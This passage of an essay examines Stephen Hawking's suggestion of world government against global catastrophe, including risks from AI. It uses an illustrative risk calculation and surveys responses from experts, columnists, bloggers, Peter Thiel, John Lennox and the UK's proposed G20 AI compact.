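A simple calculation shows how these risks trade off. All the numbers in it are invented.

If the yearly risk of a global catastrophe were 0.2%, the chance of getting through a century without one would be 0.998 to the 100th power, or about 82%. The risk over the century would therefore be about 18%. If a world government halved the yearly risk to 0.1%, the risk over the century would fall to about 9.5%.

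Now let *t* be the chance that this government becomes a lasting tyranny, and count that as exactly as bad as a catastrophe. If the two risks are independent, the chance of avoiding both is 90.5% × (1 − *t*). This is better than 82% only if *t* is below about 9.5%. (The figure of 9.5% comes up twice because the government removes a risk of about 0.1% a year and leaves a risk of 0.1% a year.)

If tyranny is *w* times as bad as a catastrophe, the limit becomes roughly 0.086 ÷ (*w* − 0.095), where 0.086 is the fall in the century's risk. The table gives the limit for several values of *w* and for other changes to the starting case.

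| Assumption changed | World government is worth having if its chance of lasting tyranny is below |
|---|---|
| None | 9.5% |
| Tyranny is half as bad as catastrophe | 21% |
| Tyranny is twice as bad | 4.5% |
| Tyranny is ten times as bad | 0.9% |
| World government cuts the yearly risk by only a tenth | 2% |
| Treaties alone would cut the yearly risk to 0.15% | 4.9% |
| Without a world government, there is a 3% chance of lasting tyranny anyway | 12% |
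| The yearly risk is 1%, and world government halves it | 40% |

The row on treaties matters most for Hawking's suggestion, because a world government should be compared with the best that states could do by agreement. In this example, a moderately successful treaty halves the highest risk of tyranny worth accepting in exchange for a world government.

Giving a catastrophe and a lasting tyranny equal weight makes sense if the catastrophe kills everyone. The philosopher Toby Ord, whom 80,000 Hours quotes, classes an irreversible dystopia alongside extinction because humanity would lose almost all of its future in either case. Bostrom's threshold for devastation is much lower, at the death of 15% of the world's people or a halving of world output for more than a decade. Humanity could recover from that, so anyone who cares mainly about the distant future should count a lasting tyranny as many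 times worse and accept only a tiny chance of it.

Existing estimates do not answer the question. Somin guessed on The Volokh Conspiracy that, if a world government formed, the chance of global totalitarianism within a century or two would be "far less than 50%", which could mean 30% or 3%. Caplan's 5% cannot be used in the table either, because it covers a thousand years and includes futures without a world government.

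The yearly risk of catastrophe is just as uncertain. The world has gone about eighty years since 1945 without a nuclear war. The chance of that was about 85% if the risk was 0.2% a year, and still about 45% if the risk was 1% a year. So the record is consistent with both the starting case, where the limit is 9.5%, and the last row of the table, where the limit is 40%.

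## How the remark was used in arguments about AI and sovereignty

Most writers who quoted Hawking on world government only reported the remark. Four pieces that argue about it have turned up, all from 9 and 10 March 2017. They are an article in The Christian Science Monitor, a column in The Washington Times and two blog posts. The Monitor asked experts how the world should govern AI, while the other three attacked world government. Later writers have made much the same arguments without mentioning Hawking. They include the investor Peter Thiel, who lectured on the subject in 2025 and 2026.

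### Four experts on governing AI

Of the four experts whom The Christian Science Monitor quoted, only Bostrom came close to agreeing with Hawking. He thought that "much improved global governance may be necessary" for advanced AI and other big challenges. That is weaker than world government, but he also treated world government as the natural next stage. He wrote that people had already gone from hunter-gatherer bands to chiefdoms, city-states, nation-states and the present system of states and international institutions, and "One more hop and we are there", though he did not expect this to happen soon.

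The history of states growing larger is a weak reason to expect a world government. Rulers often enlarged their states by conquest or joined forces against a common enemy, but a world government would have no outside enemy. The number of states has also increased since 1945. The United Nations began with 51 members and now has 193, largely because empires broke up.

Amy Webb, who founded the forecasting firm Future Today Institute, took the dangers of AI seriously. She compared a self-teaching system to a pupil who learns that 1 + 1 is 3 and then teaches the next class. She liked the idea of international standards but doubted they would arrive in time, since states could not even agree on climate change. Her forecast has held up fairly well. In late 2026 the British government was still seeking agreement on basic principles for AI and hoped to get it in 2027, ten years after Hawking's interview.

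Edward Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton, worried more about jobs. He thought workers might lack the skills employers wanted, and the gains from AI might go mostly to owners of capital and some highly skilled people. He proposed public policies to spread the gains, and a national government can adopt such policies by itself. As for AI running out of control, he saw no "sound basis in computer science for concluding that machine intelligence will suddenly accelerate".

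That position was reasonable in 2017 but is much harder to defend now. The main reason to expect an acceleration is that AI could take over improving AI, so that each generation builds the next one faster. On 30 November 2026, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, warned a parliamentary committee that the world might be approaching the point where AI development needs little or no human involvement. He had consulted the government's AI Security Institute and the heads of AI companies (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). He said self-improving AI "has come a lot closer in recent months" (CNA, *UK's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026). There is now a sound basis for expecting an acceleration, though how sudden it will be is still open.

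Scott Wallsten, president of the Technology Policy Institute, wanted research before any local, national or international policy. He asked, for example, whether pedestrians who expect AI-driven cars to stop for them will start crossing against the light. Research first is good advice when mistakes are small and people can correct them. It also suits Hawking's wish to identify threats sooner, but fits less well with his wish to act before they get out of control, because the research may take longer than the threat allows. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), the AI Security Institute has said that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that no reliable proof exists that they will work on more powerful systems. Governments could therefore wait a long time for the "solid understanding" Wallsten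 asked for.

None of the four experts took up Hawking's warning about tyranny in the replies that the Monitor quoted.

### The case for sovereignty

The Monitor expected conservatives to find Hawking's idea hard to accept. In a column published the same day, a Washington Times columnist introduced Hawking as a "physicist of the left" and an atheist, then objected that world government would conflict with American sovereignty and with the principle that rights come "from God — not government". The column is an example of anti-globalist commentary, which treats international institutions as a threat to national sovereignty and sometimes as a deliberate plot.

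A world government would by definition end American sovereignty, along with every other country's, and people who favour one have already accepted this. The columnist needed to show that Americans would lose more than they gained, but quoted Hawking on nuclear and biological war without discussing whether either was a real danger.

The point about rights also does not, by itself, rule out a world government. If rights come from God, no government grants them, whatever its size, and what matters is whether a government respects them. The American Declaration of Independence states that people set up governments to secure rights they already have, and a world government could in principle do that. The real worry for someone with these beliefs is tyranny, a possibility Hawking had raised himself.

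The columnist never mentions this warning, but had probably seen it, because the column cites The Independent's article, which printed it. Omitting the warning made Hawking look more naive, but it also left out the column's best argument, which Hawking had already conceded.

In a blog post the next day, Duigon (2017) also left out Hawking's warning, then made the same point against him as if Hawking had never thought of it. Duigon mocked the belief that rulers with more power will use it "more wisely, humanely, and responsibly". He also wrote that Hawking had made the remark on a visit to India, probably because Duigon had read about it on the Indian news site Zee News.

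What appears to be a reader's comment on the post is sharper, because it applies Hawking's point about inherited aggression to the people who would run the world government. The commenter asks who is going to "rein THEM in". National governments have the same problem, and deal with it by having officials check one another and by letting voters remove them. A world government could do both, but it would have no rival states to put pressure on it from outside.

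Kiwiwit (2017), a libertarian blogger in New Zealand, was the only one of the three critics to report Hawking's warning, and made the best case against him. The post, "Hawking wants to put the fox in charge of the henhouse", draws on Steven Pinker's *The Better Angels of Our Nature*, in which he argues that violence of every kind has declined since the Middle Ages. Kiwiwit concluded that powerful governments, not violent individuals, threaten humanity's survival. Kiwiwit therefore recommended diversifying, as an investor would, by moving power to smaller units and settling other planets, which Hawking also wanted.

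Hawking was worried about how much damage aggression can now do rather than how often people fight, so Pinker's trend does not resolve his concern. A nuclear war could still happen in a world with very few wars.

Kiwiwit considered only tyranny, which diversifying does protect against, but it does not protect against a danger that spreads. Suppose, for illustration, that each of 200 states has a 0.1% chance every year of letting a deadly engineered virus escape. The chance of at least one escape in a given year is 1 − 0.999<sup>200</sup>, or about 18%, and the virus would spread to other states. An AI that copied itself from country to country would pose much the same danger. A single government would not lower that figure by itself, but strict rules for every laboratory would, and 200 independent states will struggle to agree on them.

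People seem to have stopped using the remark in arguments after that week. Two days after Hawking's death, Storms (2018) responded to his predictions of doom in *Stephen Hawking, the End of the World, and the Bible*, singling out an asteroid strike and a takeover by AI. In September 2026, the British site LADbible ran an article about Hawking's warnings about AI. The Russian translation, InoSMI's *Угроза для человечества* (2026) ("A threat to humanity"), covers what he told the BBC and Wired but does not mention world government. Its headline says his "prophecy" is starting to come true, although the text says there is no proof of this.

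### World federalists

No world federalist text that quotes Hawking's remark has turned up, though there may well be one among the many books and papers on the subject. World federalists seem the people most likely to quote him, since they want states to join a global federation, much as the American states joined a national one.

DeMarinis (2022), in *A Government Whose Time Has Come*, makes the federalist case without mentioning Hawking or AI. He points out that Russia has used its veto in the UN Security Council to block resolutions on its invasion of Ukraine, and that the United States left the Paris climate agreement without any real penalty. He wants an elected world government with its own peacekeeping force, and national armies no bigger than internal policing requires. Like Bostrom, he sees a long historical movement towards larger political units, but unlike Bostrom, he calls the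 last step to world government inevitable.

The Washington Times columnist thought world government was contrary to America's founding, while DeMarinis takes the founding as his model. In 1787 delegates from separate states created a federal government over some objections, and that government later stopped the South from seceding, which it had tried to do to preserve slavery. But keeping the South in took a civil war, and a world government could not safely fight one against a member that still had nuclear weapons.

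### Thiel and the fear of catastrophe

Thiel co-founded PayPal and the data-analysis company Palantir, which sells surveillance technology to governments. He explained his fear of world government to Ross Douthat of The New York Times in a June 2025 interview, which Dragu quotes at length in *AI: The Globalists' Tool for World Government*. Thiel accepted that AI carries risks, but argued that when people fear for humanity's survival, their "default political solution" is "one-world governance". He said they imagine a United Nations "with real teeth" for nuclear weapons, and would want a world government to control all the computers and "log every single keystroke" for AI. He wondered whether that would mean going "from the frying pan into the fire".

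This is close to what Hawking said, except that Hawking trusted people to cope. Thiel thinks a tyrant would gain power through the fear of catastrophe. In a conversation published by the Hoover Institution, he applied this to the Antichrist, the deceiver who in Christian tradition rules the world shortly before its end. In older stories, the Antichrist won power with hypnotic speeches, which Thiel considered a plot hole. He thought the atomic bomb resolved it, because the Antichrist now "takes over by talking about Armageddon".

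The weakest step in Thiel's argument is the one about keystrokes. Under Barnett and Scher's plan, inspectors would monitor specialised chips and could ignore almost every laptop. Thiel would be closer to right if people could one day build a dangerous AI on ordinary computers, because a ban would then raise the same surveillance problem as engineered viruses.

Thiel has since become more specific about who is helping the Antichrist. In a 2026 essay for the religious magazine First Things, he and Sam Wolfe describe the Antichrist as a kindly administrator who talks of safety and global coordination. They call climate activists and AI safety researchers his unwitting "legionnaires", because these groups campaign for the treaties and AI moratoriums he would need to rule. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet*, remarks that this Antichrist looks exactly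 like the people who want to regulate Thiel. That resemblance is a reason to examine the argument carefully, but it doesn't refute it. Lichtenberg's better objection is that the theory makes honest debate impossible. If regulators serve the Antichrist, nobody needs to ask whether a particular rule is well designed.

Lichtenberg (2026), in *Peter Thiel warns the Antichrist and apocalypse are linked*, points out that countries carry out the Paris agreement through their own legislatures and courts, and that voters can remove the governments responsible. A one-world state would require much more than this kind of agreement.

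Reason (2025), a libertarian magazine, obtained recordings of Thiel's first lectures on the Antichrist and found them "surprisingly libertarian". Without the theology, his argument is much like Kiwiwit's and has the same gap. Thiel discusses the danger of central control in detail but says less about how to stop one reckless state or company from endangering everyone else.

Some heads of AI companies now take the danger of AI more seriously than Thiel does. *Peter Thiel says Obama and Pope Leo are exploiting AI fears* (Tuddenham, 2026) describes closed-door lectures in Nashville in September and October 2026, in which Thiel accused Barack Obama and Pope Leo XIV of using AI's unpopularity to make themselves popular. That September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic had called on the industry to slow the growth of AI's abilities so that safety work could catch up. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk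 backed the call. Such a slowdown needs no world government if the companies trust one another, but otherwise they will want somebody to enforce it.

### Lennox and The New American

John Lennox, a Christian apologist and emeritus professor of mathematics at Oxford, worries more that AI could be used to run a world government than that it could be used to justify one. His main evidence is China, where the authorities use cameras and face recognition to watch the public, especially the Uyghur minority. In his 2025 book on Revelation, quoted in Muehlenberg's *Lennox On AI and the End of All Things*, Lennox argues that China's social credit system, which rewards and punishes behaviour, could bring the world a step closer to a "(potentially global) dictatorship".

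Lennox also believes that the Bible foretells a world government hostile to God. Evangelicals Now's *AI ‘scarily parallels Biblical prophecy’* (2025) reports that in an article for The Times, the paper that had interviewed Hawking, he compared the book of Revelation with a scenario by the physicist Max Tegmark in which a totalitarian world government makes everyone wear a "security bracelet". In Revelation 13, nobody can buy or sell without the mark of the beast. The resemblance is not evidence that such a government is coming, because almost any story about total control would be similar: a ruler who wants obedience will try to identify people and decide who may trade. Lennox says he cannot be dogmatic about which technology the prophecy involves.

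Dragu interviewed Lennox for The New American, the magazine of the John Birch Society. The society has warned since the 1950s of a plot to create a world government. Dragu's family got out of communist Romania less than a year before the revolt that overthrew Nicolae Ceaușescu in 1989. He suggests that with modern surveillance, Ceaușescu might have seen the revolt coming and died in office. That is plausible, and it supports the worry that AI could help a regime last for a very long time.

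Dragu's claim of a deliberate plot has much less support. He cites the European Union, measures against COVID-19, and the UN's calls for cooperation on climate change and nuclear weapons. The UN made those calls publicly, and a diplomat who openly asks for a treaty is not necessarily plotting to abolish nations. His best examples of oppressive surveillance, in Romania and China, involve sovereign states spying on their own people. They are a good argument against giving any government such tools, but they offer little reason to rely on sovereignty to keep people free.

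### What Britain has proposed

Burnham wants the G20, a forum of large economies that Britain will chair in 2027, to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI. The Prime Minister's Office lists four "guardrails". AI should do what people want, and people should be able to notice and intervene when it goes wrong. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. AI should serve purposes such as science and medicine, and bad actors should be kept from using it.

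The guardrail about stepping in is close to Hawking's wish to act on threats before they get out of control. But the Compact would fall far short of a world government. Burnham has announced no world legislature, court or police force to go with it, and he wants "elected governments" to shape the future of AI. The table compares the Compact with other arrangements in this dispute.

| Arrangement | Who makes the rules? | Who enforces them? | Can a state leave? |
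|---|---|---|---|
| The world government that DeMarinis wants | An elected world government | An international force | Probably not, given his praise for stopping the South |
| The one-world state that Thiel fears | A single world authority | The same authority, by watching every computer | No |
| The European Union, which Lennox sees as a model that could go global | Common institutions and member states | National authorities and a common court | Yes, and Britain did |
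| The Paris climate agreement | States, by negotiation | Each state, at home | Yes, and the United States did |
| The Manchester Compact | G20 governments, by negotiation | Presumably each state, at home | Presumably yes |

Britain intends to seek this agreement before it passes its own AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). If the other G20 members stall, Britain could go for some time with neither.

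DeMarinis complained that the United States could leave the Paris agreement without consequences. That should reassure people who fear a world government, because a treaty that a state is free to leave can hardly take away its sovereignty. This freedom is also the main weakness of anything like the Compact for people who fear losing control of AI, since the countries with the most advanced AI would gain the most by leaving.
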